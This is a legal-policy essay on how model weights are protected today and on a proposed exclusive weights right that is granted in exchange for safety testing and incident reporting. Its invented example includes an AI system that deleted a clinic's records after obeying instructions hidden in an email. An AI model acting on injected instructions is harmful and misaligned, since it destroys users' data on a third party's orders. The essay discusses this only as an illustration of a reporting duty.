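# Trading legal protection of model weights for transparency and safety duties

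## What model weights are and how the law protects them today

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it responds. They are the main commercial asset of many AI companies, yet it is doubtful whether the companies legally own them. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute that gives developers an exclusive right in weights, which would let them stop others from using or copying the weights even if those others had obtained them without wrongdoing. Developers rely mainly on secrecy and contract. A conditional weights right would add an exclusive right that lasts only while its holder discloses how it built and tested a model and reports safety incidents. The idea is based on the patent bargain, the theory that the state gives an inventor a time-limited exclusive right in return for publishing how the invention works. Developers'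 interest in such an exchange would depend a good deal on what protection they already have.

### The file and the ways to profit from it

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe weights as large arrays of numbers, often billions of them, which do nothing until a separate program runs them. That program is usually simple to rewrite for anyone who has the weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, give the standard rule for each adjustment:

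$$\mathbf{W} \leftarrow \mathbf{W} - \alpha \frac{1}{|X|}\nabla_{\mathbf{W}} L(X,\mathbf{W})$$

Here W stands for all the weights, X for a batch of training examples, L for a measure of how badly the model predicts that batch, and α for the step size. People choose the data, the design of the network and the step size, but the arithmetic then determines each individual weight, which matters a great deal for copyright.

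The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 in that paper has 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, or about 140 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. Producing such a file is expensive. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on guarding weights against theft, puts the computing budget for a state-of-the-art model in the millions of dollars, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites hundreds of millions and sometimes billions at the frontier. A competitor who obtains the file can run or adapt it at almost no extra cost.

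The most obvious way to profit from someone else's weights is to steal the file, as a hacker or an employee might. A rival can also pay for access to the model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) notes that distillation can produce a working substitute without access to the original parameters. According to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the word once meant training a small "student" model on the full set of probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible outputs. It now also covers training on question-and-answer pairs, or using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Ordinary developers do this routinely, but the scale of some Chinese efforts made it a diplomatic dispute in 2026.

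The remaining route is for a rival to download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and ignore the developer's licence. These routes are easy to combine. In 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca by training Llama's weights on answers from ChatGPT, and got output similar to ChatGPT's from a much smaller model.

### Copyright

US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine generated from a prompt, because a person must have "actually formed" the traditional elements of authorship, and it likens prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to training. They argue that a developer who picks a dataset and a training method has no more control over the resulting numbers than a user has over a generated picture, and perhaps less. Copyright also excludes any "procedure,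 process, system, method of operation", and it is hard to describe weights as anything else.

Courts have long protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although hardly anyone can read it. Downloading a weights file makes a verbatim copy, as pirating software does. But it seems to me right to distinguish weights from object code because they are not translated from something a programmer wrote, though no court has had to draw that distinction. According to the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026. According to Chambers' EU chapter, such copyright is doubtful and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on it. Franceschelli and colleagues leave open whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters could make the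 trainers authors.

Developers could try to protect the weights indirectly, through copyright in related material. The code that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but a rival can run the same weights with different code. Developers could claim the training set as an original compilation, but scraping whatever is on the internet involves little creative selection. A developer could also make a model memorise text that the developer owns, then argue that the weights are a copy of that text.

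Few developers will want that last argument to succeed, because authors and publishers are using it against them. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were reproductions of the lyrics. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that if weights contain copies in this sense, making the model infringes copyright, and so does every later download of it.

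Meta informally tested copyright protection for model weights in 2023, when it sent takedown notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act over unofficial copies of Llama online. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. In its January 2025 report on AI outputs, the US Copyright Office rejected the argument that foreign distillation of American models warranted new law, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

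### The EU database right

The European Union's 1996 Database Directive created a sui generis right, which is an exclusive right designed for one kind of subject matter and separate from patent and copyright law. It covers databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if they involved no creativity. The Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* that money spent on creating the contents does not count.

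Sousa e Silva (2024) argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* that weights may qualify as protected databases. The Database Directive's recitals list "numbers" among the things a database can hold, provided the items are independent, systematically arranged and individually accessible. Weights are individually accessible because anyone with the file can look up a given weight. An older ruling, *OPAP*, required that items keep their value when separated from the rest. But in *Verlag Esterbauer* the court accepted a topographical map as a database and judged extracted items by their value to any interested third party.

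The investment requirement is harder to meet, because training appears to create the weights and the court excluded investment in creation. Sousa e Silva argues that the weights represent information already present in the training data, or that numbers exist beforehand and training collects and orders them. If either argument holds, the developer gets 15 years of protection, and a substantial new investment such as retraining could start a fresh term. The right would bind people who never signed a contract. It would also apply to someone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a new purpose), as long as a substantial part of the original remains. Only makers based in the EU could claim it.

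The argument about pre-existing numbers is too broad. Every number exists beforehand in that sense, so no one could ever create numerical data, and the court's distinction would be irrelevant to such data. The claim that training reorganises existing information is stronger. Franceschelli and colleagues, who see weights as a compressed form of the training set, also think a case can be made for the database right. But a single weight conveys no information on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of independent items. Chambers places weights in the EU under trade secrets and contract.

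Sousa e Silva disagrees with Henderson and Lemley less than their conclusions suggest. Henderson and Lemley write about the United States, which has no database right, and conclude that weights are mostly unprotectable there. Sousa e Silva also thinks copyright fits weights poorly, mainly because they are functional. The open question between them is whether the European database right covers weights, and the Court of Justice's case law on the creation of data makes that hard to argue.

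### Patents on training methods

Nobody can patent bare numbers in the United States, because they fall outside the statute's categories of invention. A training method or network design may qualify. In *Recentive Analytics v Fox*, the federal appeals court for patents held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough to qualify. The Patent Office has since become more favorable to machine learning patents. Under its 2025 decision in *Ex parte Desjardins*, examiners should ask whether a claim improves how computers work or advances another technical field. The European Patent Office treats models as mathematical methods, patentable only where they help solve a technical problem.

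Unlike a trade secret, a patent binds even a rival who arrives at the same method independently. But a patent on a training method protects weights poorly, because someone who copies the weights can run them without training anything, and so without carrying out the patented steps. Someone who distills the model may well use a different method.

Patents disclose less than the phrase "patent bargain" implies. Applicants must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the US patent appeal board has rejected claims whose applicants disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system produced its scores. In *Ex parte Kirti*, however, identifying the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training procedure was enough. US law does not require applicants to deposit the training data with an official body, and European examiners generally do not need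 the particular dataset either. The public learns how to reproduce the invention but does not receive the weights or any information about how a finished model behaves when people misuse it.

Many developers do not want to disclose even that much. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) notes that a patent application can be published as soon as 18 months after filing. The patent owner then has to detect infringement inside competitors' secret systems.

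### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects against improper acquisition for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights on a secure server fit this definition well. The holder doesn't have to register or publish anything, and the protection can last indefinitely. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, notes that the holder may be able to restrict use of the information or seek damages after a hack or a breach of confidence.

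A Chinese case suggests that a company can prove the theft of something as opaque as a neural network. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (Wu and Zheng, 2026), a review of Chinese trade-secret rulings, describes a December 2025 judgment of the Supreme People's Court over software that recognises a pointing fingertip. The plaintiff had spent 17 months on its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images. Its former technology chief founded a company that supplied a comparable product in under two months. The court looked at what the two products did and at the implausibly short development time, instead of insisting on a line-by-line comparison of code. It required the defendants to show where their technology came from, and they could not. The secrets at issue were code and data, but the same reasoning would suit weights.

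Trade-secret law is much weaker against distillation. It permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, and a model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* reports the counter-argument that a distiller does more than study a finished product, because it takes the accumulated "learned representations" that cost billions to produce. *Compulife v Newman* is a partial precedent, in which a US appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that were individually public. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case because it concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, and thinks a claim against distillation as the labs describe it is very unlikely to succeed. The claim would be stronger against a distiller who obtained hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities.

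Open-weight developers have no trade secret in the weights they release, because publication ends secrecy. If a developer's weights are stolen and spread across the internet, the developer may be able to sue only the thief.

### Terms of use

The remaining protection is contract, which developers use freely. Henderson and Lemley collected terms in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban in the Llama 3.1 licence and asked developers to put "Llama" in the names of derivative models.

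These terms bind only the people who accept them. A user can post a model's answers online, where a competitor who never accepted the terms may collect them. People also regularly re-upload open weights with the licence altered or missing. An open-source licence is normally enforceable through copyright, because copying that breaks its conditions is infringement. If weights are not protected by copyright, the developer can at best sue those who accepted the licence for breach of contract.

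Even that contract claim may fail in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Since *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), many courts have allowed contract claims, reasoning that they require an agreement and copyright claims do not. More recently, courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, have become less willing to allow them where the contract in effect creates a copyright. Terms that ban competing are also open to antitrust challenges. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for an injunction or damages to enforce its terms.

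The practical sanction is to close the user's account, which works only for models behind an interface. Users who return under false identities may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking statute, but an ordinary breach of terms generally does not violate it since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*. Congress has also been looking at access and detection. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported a proposal for federal guidance on countering distillation.

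### The Beijing ruling

The closest example of a court protecting weights as such comes from China. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. Its developers had trained the model on artists' drawings paired with real-life images. Seven weeks later Yiruike's app B612 offered a similar effect. Douyin's operator sued to stop the copying and asked for more than five million yuan.

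On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin against Yiruike. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court declined to apply copyright and relied instead on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on honest business conduct. The companies' models were highly similar in structure and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that process images, and Yiruike produced no adequate evidence of independent development. According to the summary translated in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court also reasoned that Douyin's investment had given it a competitive advantage, that Yiruike had saved the cost of data and training by using Douyin's model directly, and that the two companies' effects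 competed for the same users. The Supreme People's Court chose the case as an example for other courts that September.

This protection is weaker than an exclusive right. Douyin had to show that a competitor used the parameters directly and damaged its market, so a researcher who copied them for study would probably be safe, and a distiller who never accessed them might be too. But the clause can apply where trade-secret law does not. Wu and Zheng describe another Beijing case, about a collection of Mandarin speech recordings, whose owner had lost its trade secret by publishing a download link. The appeal court still found unfair competition because a rival had ignored the open-source terms and offered the recordings to attract users. An open-weight developer might have a better chance with that argument in China than with a licence claim in the United States.

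Patent law is the only regime now available that requires publication in return for protection. None of the regimes makes protection depend on testing a model or reporting problems with it.

| Regime | What it protects in a model | For how long | Disclosure it asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Code that people wrote; probably not weights | Usually the author's life plus 70 years | None |
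| EU database right | Investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting data; weights only on a contested reading | 15 years, with a new term after substantial new investment | None |
| Patent | Eligible training methods and designs; not the numbers | 20 years from filing | Enough published detail to reproduce the invention; generally not the dataset |
| Trade secret | Weights, data and know-how, against theft and breach of confidence | While secrecy lasts | None; publication ends protection |
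| Terms of use | Whatever the user agreed to, against that user only | While the agreement binds | None |
| Chinese unfair competition law | Structure and parameters, against direct use by a competitor | No fixed term | None |

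## The case for a right granted in exchange for disclosure and safety duties

Supporters of a conditional right in model weights start from patent law, under which governments have granted exclusive rights in exchange for information for more than two centuries. They must also show that the public is entitled to ask for more information than patents now provide, and that the extra information should be about safety.

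### The patent bargain in the courts

The first US patent statute, passed in 1790, offered inventors a monopoly of up to 14 years in exchange for disclosure, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Amgen v Sanofi* (2023). Applicants had to give the Secretary of State a description precise enough for a skilled worker to make the invention. Morten (2026), in *The Second Patent Bargain*, cites research by Oren Bracha that traces the theory behind this exchange to England in the 1770s. Morten also quotes the Supreme Court's modern version from *Universal Oil v Globe Oil* (1944), under which detailed disclosure lets others practise the invention once the monopoly ends and shows the industry what the monopoly covers.

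An inventor can also decline the exchange and keep the invention secret. The Supreme Court considered this option in *Kewanee Oil v Bicron* (1974). A division of Kewanee had spent 17 years and over $1 million learning to grow 17-inch crystals for detecting radiation, and it kept its methods secret. Former employees helped to set up Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size in about eight months. An appeals court had held that federal patent law displaced Ohio's trade-secret law, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that trade-secret law offers weaker protection than a patent, because rivals may lawfully work out a secret for themselves, so anyone with a clearly patentable invention would almost always choose the patent. The Court added that a state law could not stand if it created a substantial risk that such inventors would stay away from patents.

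Justice Marshall agreed with the result but doubted the prediction. Protection without a time limit can be worth more than a patent, which then lasted 17 years, to a company that uses its invention itself, and Marshall thought this case might well be an example. He agreed with the result because he concluded that Congress meant only to offer inventors the exchange, not to push them into it by removing every alternative.

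The majority in *Kewanee* also considered secrets whose owners know they cannot patent them. Abolishing trade-secret protection for these secrets would lead to very little new disclosure, since the owners have no patent to apply for. Weights are secrets of this kind in the United States, where nobody can patent bare numbers. A conditional right would give the owners of weights something to apply for, and Marshall's doubt about whether they would apply would then matter.

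*Amgen* concerned how much an inventor must disclose in return for a given amount of exclusivity. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein. It claimed every antibody that did the same, potentially millions, and offered two methods for finding the rest. The Court unanimously held the claims invalid because the methods amounted to "little more than two research assignments". An inventor who claims a whole class must enable others to make and use all of it. The Court relied partly on its 1854 decision against Samuel Morse, who had described one telegraph and claimed every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance. It also quoted Justice Story, who wrote in 1813 that a patentee whose description is too obscure to follow is "defrauding the public of all the consideration".

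### From teaching an invention to showing that it is safe

A patent application explains how to make something, but often only an early version of it. *New and Heightened Public–Private Quid Pro Quos* (Lee, 2024) starts from an argument that vaccine makers used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their patents should have taught the public how to make the vaccines. Yet when developing countries asked for a waiver of the patents, the companies replied that it would achieve little, because nobody could manufacture the vaccines without know-how that the patents did not contain.

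Lee traces the gap to the rules on timing and enforcement. Inventors file early, and the law judges their disclosure as of the filing date, so whatever they learn while turning the invention into a product stays private. US law requires applicants to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, called the "best mode". But in 2011 Congress stopped courts from invalidating a patent for breach of that duty, which Lee says left it with essentially no force. Lee would restore the penalty and, more controversially, require patentees to update their disclosure of the best mode for about five years after filing or lose their claims. Where a company has already given manufacturing details to a regulator in confidence, the patent could be used to make the company publish them.

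These proposals would still mainly help competitors, who want to make the product. Morten goes further and asks for safety and effectiveness data in return for longer drug patents. The difference matters considerably for AI, because full instructions for building a powerful model would help rivals and possibly criminals, while a record of how the model behaved in tests would help customers, researchers and regulators. The patent analogy is strongest here, since the developer has both kinds of information and outsiders cannot easily get either.

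The analogy does not establish that exclusivity is the right thing to offer in return for disclosure. Lee also describes governments paying for technical information. In 2020 a US biomedical research agency signed a $483 million contract with Moderna. According to an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen, the contract gave the agency access to the entire vaccine recipe and unlimited rights in data first produced with the contract's funds. A government that buys or subsidises AI could ask for test results on the same terms.

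### Earlier proposals for a right in trained models

Japan's government considered a dedicated right well before the current dispute over distillation. A committee under its Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters (知的財産戦略本部) published *新たな情報財検討委員会報告書* (2017), a report on "new information assets". The report dealt with exact copies of a trained model, fine-tuned versions and distilled models. The committee heard that it would be technically hard to show that a fine-tuned or distilled model came from another model. Copyright would therefore be of little use against these models, even if it covered trained models.

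The committee then mentioned a new right in trained models, combined with a duty to mark their outputs. This is a kind of conditional right, but the proposal takes up only part of one sentence and specifies no term, register or penalty. Members warned against haste because the technology was changing quickly, distillation could still produce a model that performed almost as well, and the right might be valid only in Japan. The committee left the matter for further study and preferred to work on contracts and patents.

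The committee gave more thought to conditional rights in valuable data. One option was an exclusive right whose holder must license anyone willing to accept fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Another was a right to be paid for the use of the data, but not to stop it. Some members thought that clear rules like these would reassure cautious companies. Others replied that companies tend to avoid taking licences even on reasonable terms, and would build everything themselves. The committee postponed these options too, and advised against a full property right for the time being.

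Other Japanese documents of the period were no more definite. 知財ぷりずむ's *「知的財産推進計画2017」の概要について* (2017), a summary of that year's national plan by the Cabinet Office's secretariat, listed the protection of trained models among the unresolved questions and noted that such models require heavy investment. By June 2026 the government was emphasising other issues. Jiji Press' *Japan to Draw Up Rules to Protect Intellectual Property in AI Age* reported that a new plan responds to creators' worries about copyright violations. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*, adds that the plan sets up work on a transparency code for generative AI.

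*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more complete proposal, but it covers only the duties and not legal protection for weights. It proposes that national governments keep a register of the most advanced models. Developers would register each model before deploying it publicly, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Each entry would list the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, its general design, its security measures, any evaluation results, and how the developer monitors the model in use. Developers who did not comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover, and businesses using a model would have to check that it was registered. The proposal draws on existing registers of drugs, chemicals, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues note that US drug regulation combines registration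 with temporary exclusive rights for new drugs, but their own scheme relies on penalties.

The Japanese right, this register and Lee's updating duty provide most of the elements of a conditional right over model weights. The version below is a reconstruction from those elements, and its numbers are illustrative.

### Why the right would have to be sui generis

The Berne Convention makes it difficult to attach these duties to copyright, which otherwise looks like the easiest place to put such a right. Article 5(2) forbids member countries to make foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities, such as registration and deposit. A duty to run safety tests is a less obvious example of a formality, but a country that cancelled a foreigner's copyright over a missing incident report would find that hard to defend under the article. Countries may impose formalities on their own authors, and the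 United States requires American works to be registered before the owner can sue. If copyright in weights carried conditions, domestic developers would therefore have to meet them, while foreign rivals would get the same protection without doing so.

Patent law allows disclosure requirements, but it suits model weights poorly. A Japanese study, *Research Paper Concerning How the Creations Made by Use of AI*, concluded that a trained model could qualify for protection if the law defines it as a program together with its parameters. Parameters alone would generally count as data and fall outside the Patent Act. Protecting only the combination is a weak safeguard for the weights, because a copyist can run them with other code.

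A sui generis right avoids both problems as long as copyright does not already cover weights. If a court decided that it did, developers would have decades of unconditional protection and little reason to accept duties in exchange for five more years. A careful statute would say that weights as such are outside copyright, though other countries might dispute this under the treaty.

A government also could not easily force developers into the scheme by withdrawing trade-secret protection from weights, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, obliges members to protect trade secrets. For weights, then, the answer to Marshall's question is fairly clearly that a government can offer the exchange but has to leave secrecy available as an alternative.

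### Designing the right

The first choice is what counts as copying. The Japanese committee distinguished patents, which bind even someone who arrives at the invention independently, from copyright, which does not apply to coincidental matches. Weights need only the weaker protection, like copyright's. Two training runs that start from different random values will not produce the same billions of numbers by chance, so a right against copying would apply to nearly everyone who has the file.

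The right would have to cover close derivatives, or a copyist could evade it by training the model a little further. A court can often recognise such a derivative from its parameters, much as the Beijing court did with Douyin's manga filter. The court would need expert help, because a copyist can reorder the units inside a layer, together with their connections, which moves almost every parameter without changing the model's behaviour.

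Distilled models are harder to cover. A right over any model that performs like the registered one would resemble Morse's claim to every electromagnetic telegraph and the *Amgen* claims to every antibody with a given function, both of which the Supreme Court rejected. Drafters could avoid this problem by prohibiting only training on the registered model's answers. That would protect independent developers, but the holder would have to prove where a rival's training data came from, and the prohibition would also cover a great deal of routine work. A moderate scheme would cover the weight file and models made by modifying it, and leave distillation to contract and other law. This makes the right less attractive to developers who keep their weights secret and worry mainly about distillation.

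A twenty-year term, like that of a patent, would outlast the commercial life of almost any model. Five years from first deployment is more realistic and matches the period for which Lee would have patentees update their disclosures. Each new version would need its own registration, which would not extend the protection of the old one. Otherwise a developer could extend the right indefinitely by retraining the model. The EU database right may allow a similar indefinite extension.

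Developers would register models before deployment, as McKernon and colleagues propose, but registration would be voluntary. The registry would check that the filing is complete without judging whether the model is good. It would also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code computed from its contents, so that a hosting company could check what it was about to run. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so someone would have to keep a sealed copy of the weights to identify derivatives. A central store of valuable models would attract thieves, so it might be safer for each developer to use an approved escrow company.

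The registry would then have to decide who can see which information. The split below uses much of the list from McKernon and colleagues, who want a register to be "pragmatically confidential and secure".

| Information | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model size, open or closed status, fingerprint, expiry date | Everyone | Others need to know what the right covers |
| Evaluation methods and main results | Everyone | Customers and researchers can compare models |
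| Detailed results on hacking or weapons tasks | Regulator | Publication could help attackers |
| Training data, computing power and design | Summary to everyone, details to the regulator | The details include trade secrets |
| Incident reports | Regulator at once, everyone after a fix or a fixed delay | Early publication could invite repetition |
| Weights | Sealed deposit | A court may need to compare a suspected copy |

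In the United States, a voluntary exchange has a constitutional advantage over forced disclosure. Lee notes that when a government agency forces a company to publish its trade secrets, it may be taking property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Lee argues that this problem doesn't arise when an applicant agrees in advance to disclose information in return for exclusive rights. The argument applies well to weights because the developer can refuse the exchange and rely on secrecy.

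McKernon and colleagues propose recording whatever evaluations a developer has run, with no mandatory standards. If legal protection were granted in exchange for disclosure, a developer who had run no tests could then obtain it without disclosing any results. The regulator would therefore need to set a minimum list of tests, probably covering help with cyberattacks and weapons, resistance to attempts to bypass the safeguards, and behaviour when the model acts with little supervision. It should require these tests on the exact version that the developer registers. It is harder to decide whether the model must also pass them. Requiring a pass would turn the registry into a licensing authority, but without that requirement a developer could obtain an exclusive right in a dangerous model by documenting the danger honestly. The patent tradition supports not requiring a pass, since a patent gives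 no permission to sell anything. Other law would then have to deal with the danger.

The scheme could require developers to send a short notice of an incident within three days and a full account within thirty. Both periods should start when a competent developer would have recognised the incident. Critics of patent law's best-mode rule complained that it made courts investigate what inventors privately knew, and an objective test avoids much of that problem. If the developer sells the right, the duties should pass to the buyer, as Lee suggests for patents.

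A developer that breaches its duties could have its right suspended until it corrects the breach, or lose the right permanently for deliberate concealment. The scheme would also need fines and a separate power to restrict dangerous models, whoever holds them, because cancelling the right is not always a suitable penalty. Once the right is lost, anyone may copy the model. If the developer has hidden a serious danger in a model whose weights are already circulating, cancellation makes it easier for other companies to deploy that model. Cancellation also hardly affects a developer that has kept its weights secret, since nobody else has the file to copy.

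### An invented example

Suppose a company called Oxbow trains a language model, Tern, with 70 billion weights. On 1 March 2028 it files Tern's fingerprint, a summary of its training and the required test results, and sends a sealed copy to an escrow company. A week later it publishes the weights, free for research and with a paid licence for businesses. In September it confirms its entry and adds the results of a new test.

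In November someone uploads the weights again under another name, without the licence. Quay, a hosting company, downloads them, trains the model slightly further and sells access to it. Quay never agreed to Oxbow's terms, and copyright probably doesn't protect the weights. Under the conditional right, Oxbow can sue Quay directly, and an expert who compares Quay's file with the sealed copy finds that one derives from the other.

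On 4 February 2029, a customer tells Oxbow that a system built on Tern deleted a clinic's appointment records after obeying instructions hidden in an email. Oxbow fixes its own hosted version but does not report the incident, and the three-day deadline for reporting expires on 7 February. In May, Quay's lawyers find the customer's message in documents the court ordered Oxbow to produce, and they tell the regulator. The regulator suspends the right retroactively from the missed deadline, and the suspension ends on 1 June, when Oxbow files a full account. Oxbow can claim damages from Quay for the months before 7 February and for any use after 1 June, but not for the period between. If Oxbow had also deleted the message, it would have lost the right permanently.

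Other companies that run Tern learn of the weakness almost four months late. The penalty costs Oxbow money and may make it more careful, but it does not help a second clinic that lost its records in April.

### The supporters' arguments

Oxbow's breach came to light because a defendant had a financial reason to look for it. Supporters can fairly claim this as an advantage over ordinary regulation, which depends on inspectors. Patent litigation works the same way. Sanofi defeated Amgen's patent claims by attacking Amgen's disclosure, and the patent office did not need to reopen the matter.

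Supporters also hope that holders will comply without being sued, because they want to keep the right. Whether they will depends on the sums involved. Let V be the value of the right, c the cost of reporting an incident in lost customers and lawsuits, and p the chance that someone discovers an incident the developer has hidden. Reporting costs c for certain. Hiding the incident costs c + V, but only with probability p. A developer who cares only about money will report when c is less than p(c + V), which means when

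$$V > c\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If reporting would cost $30 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the right must be worth more than $270 million for reporting to be more profitable than concealment. At a 50% chance of discovery, the threshold falls to $30 million. The duty depends heavily on detection, and it weakens as the right nears expiry and loses value. It is weakest for developers of closed models, who can still rely on secrecy if they lose the right.

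Patent law also suggests that disclosure duties need someone able to enforce them. Patent applicants must still disclose the best mode of carrying out their invention, but this duty has had little enforcement since Congress stopped defendants from challenging patents over it. Applicants for patent term extensions also have a duty of disclosure, which Morten reports has apparently never been enforced. A conditional weights right would need to let any defendant raise a breach, and preferably reward employees and researchers who report one.

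Supporters' second argument is that a developer that must file before deployment and update twice a year has to write things down while the people who made the decisions still remember them. An investigator who arrives after an accident may find that those people have left and that nobody recorded why they dropped a test. Lee gives this some support, noting that part of what inventors know is "latent", meaning that they could write it down but haven't, and that applications for drug approval can force companies to do so. Lee also warns that some expertise cannot be written down at all, and that heavier requirements can produce "data dumps" that are expensive to compile and of little use. The argument is convincing for concrete matters such as test settings, data sources and known failures, but much less so for an engineer's sense of why a model behaves oddly. It also supports early filing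 in general, which a compulsory register would achieve without any exclusive right.

The last argument is that legal protection reduces what companies lose by being open. The Court reasoned similarly in *Kewanee* that, without legal protection for secrets, companies would spend more on security, tell fewer employees what they knew, avoid licensing their methods to others, and so "hoard rather than disseminate knowledge". Companies have a similar reason to withhold weights today, because publishing them ends the trade secret. The Japanese committee heard that businesses were keeping trained models secret and selling only the results, partly because they feared distillation. A right that survived publication would let a company like Oxbow release its weights and still collect fees from commercial users.

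Such a right could help a mid-sized developer that wants to publish its weights but needs the licence income. It would do less for a company whose main fear is distillation, since the moderate scheme does not cover it and anyone who has the weights can generate unlimited training data. A national right would not stop copying abroad either. Meta released Llama's weights without such protection, so some of the exclusivity would reward developers for what they already do. If a model could give an attacker real help, encouraging its release is a drawback, because suspending the right later would not recall the copies.

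## The case for imposing the duties without granting a right

A government may also be able to obtain safety information without granting exclusive rights in return. The European Union and California already require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models and to report incidents. New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. None of them gives developers an exclusive right in return.

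People who favour this approach see safety duties as a condition of doing business. Food manufacturers have to list their ingredients and tobacco companies have to print health warnings, and neither gets a monopoly in return. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, makes the comparison with ingredient labels in a court brief it filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, and calls disclosure the lightest form of regulation. The comparison doesn't hold for every industry, since drug and pesticide companies have to test their products but also receive periods of exclusivity.

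A voluntary exchange also misses every developer that declines it. A developer will accept only if the right is worth more to it than the combined cost of the paperwork and of the reaction from customers and regulators to its test results. A company whose tests went badly expects a costlier reaction, so it is more likely to stay out, although the public most needs its results. Customers could not tell whether a developer refused because of a bad test or out of ordinary caution about secrets, since a developer that keeps its weights secret gains little from the right and has an innocent reason to refuse.

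A legislature could combine the two approaches by imposing duties on all developers and granting an exclusive right to those who disclose more than the duties require. The right would then be worth granting only if the additional disclosures justified it, which depends on how much disclosure the law can require without offering the right.

### What developers already have to do

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Kochetkov (2026) points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that authors have no other routine way to find out whether a developer respected their objections, and that the summary suits a regulator's needs better than theirs. Providers of the most powerful models, which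 the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

The American state laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Their main requirement is a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer will test for and limit these risks. California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), the vetoed bill would have required a means of shutting models down and made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

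| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | All providers, with more duties for models posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
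| What they publish | Summary of training content | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework |
| What stays confidential | Technical documentation, test details and incident reports, which go to regulators | Trade secrets and security details, which developers may redact; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, which go to the state | Trade secrets and security details, which developers may redact |
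| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No annual audit, though the Commission can evaluate a model itself | None, but large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

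Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They address an obvious weakness of safety frameworks, which is that a company can publish a good one and then ignore it.

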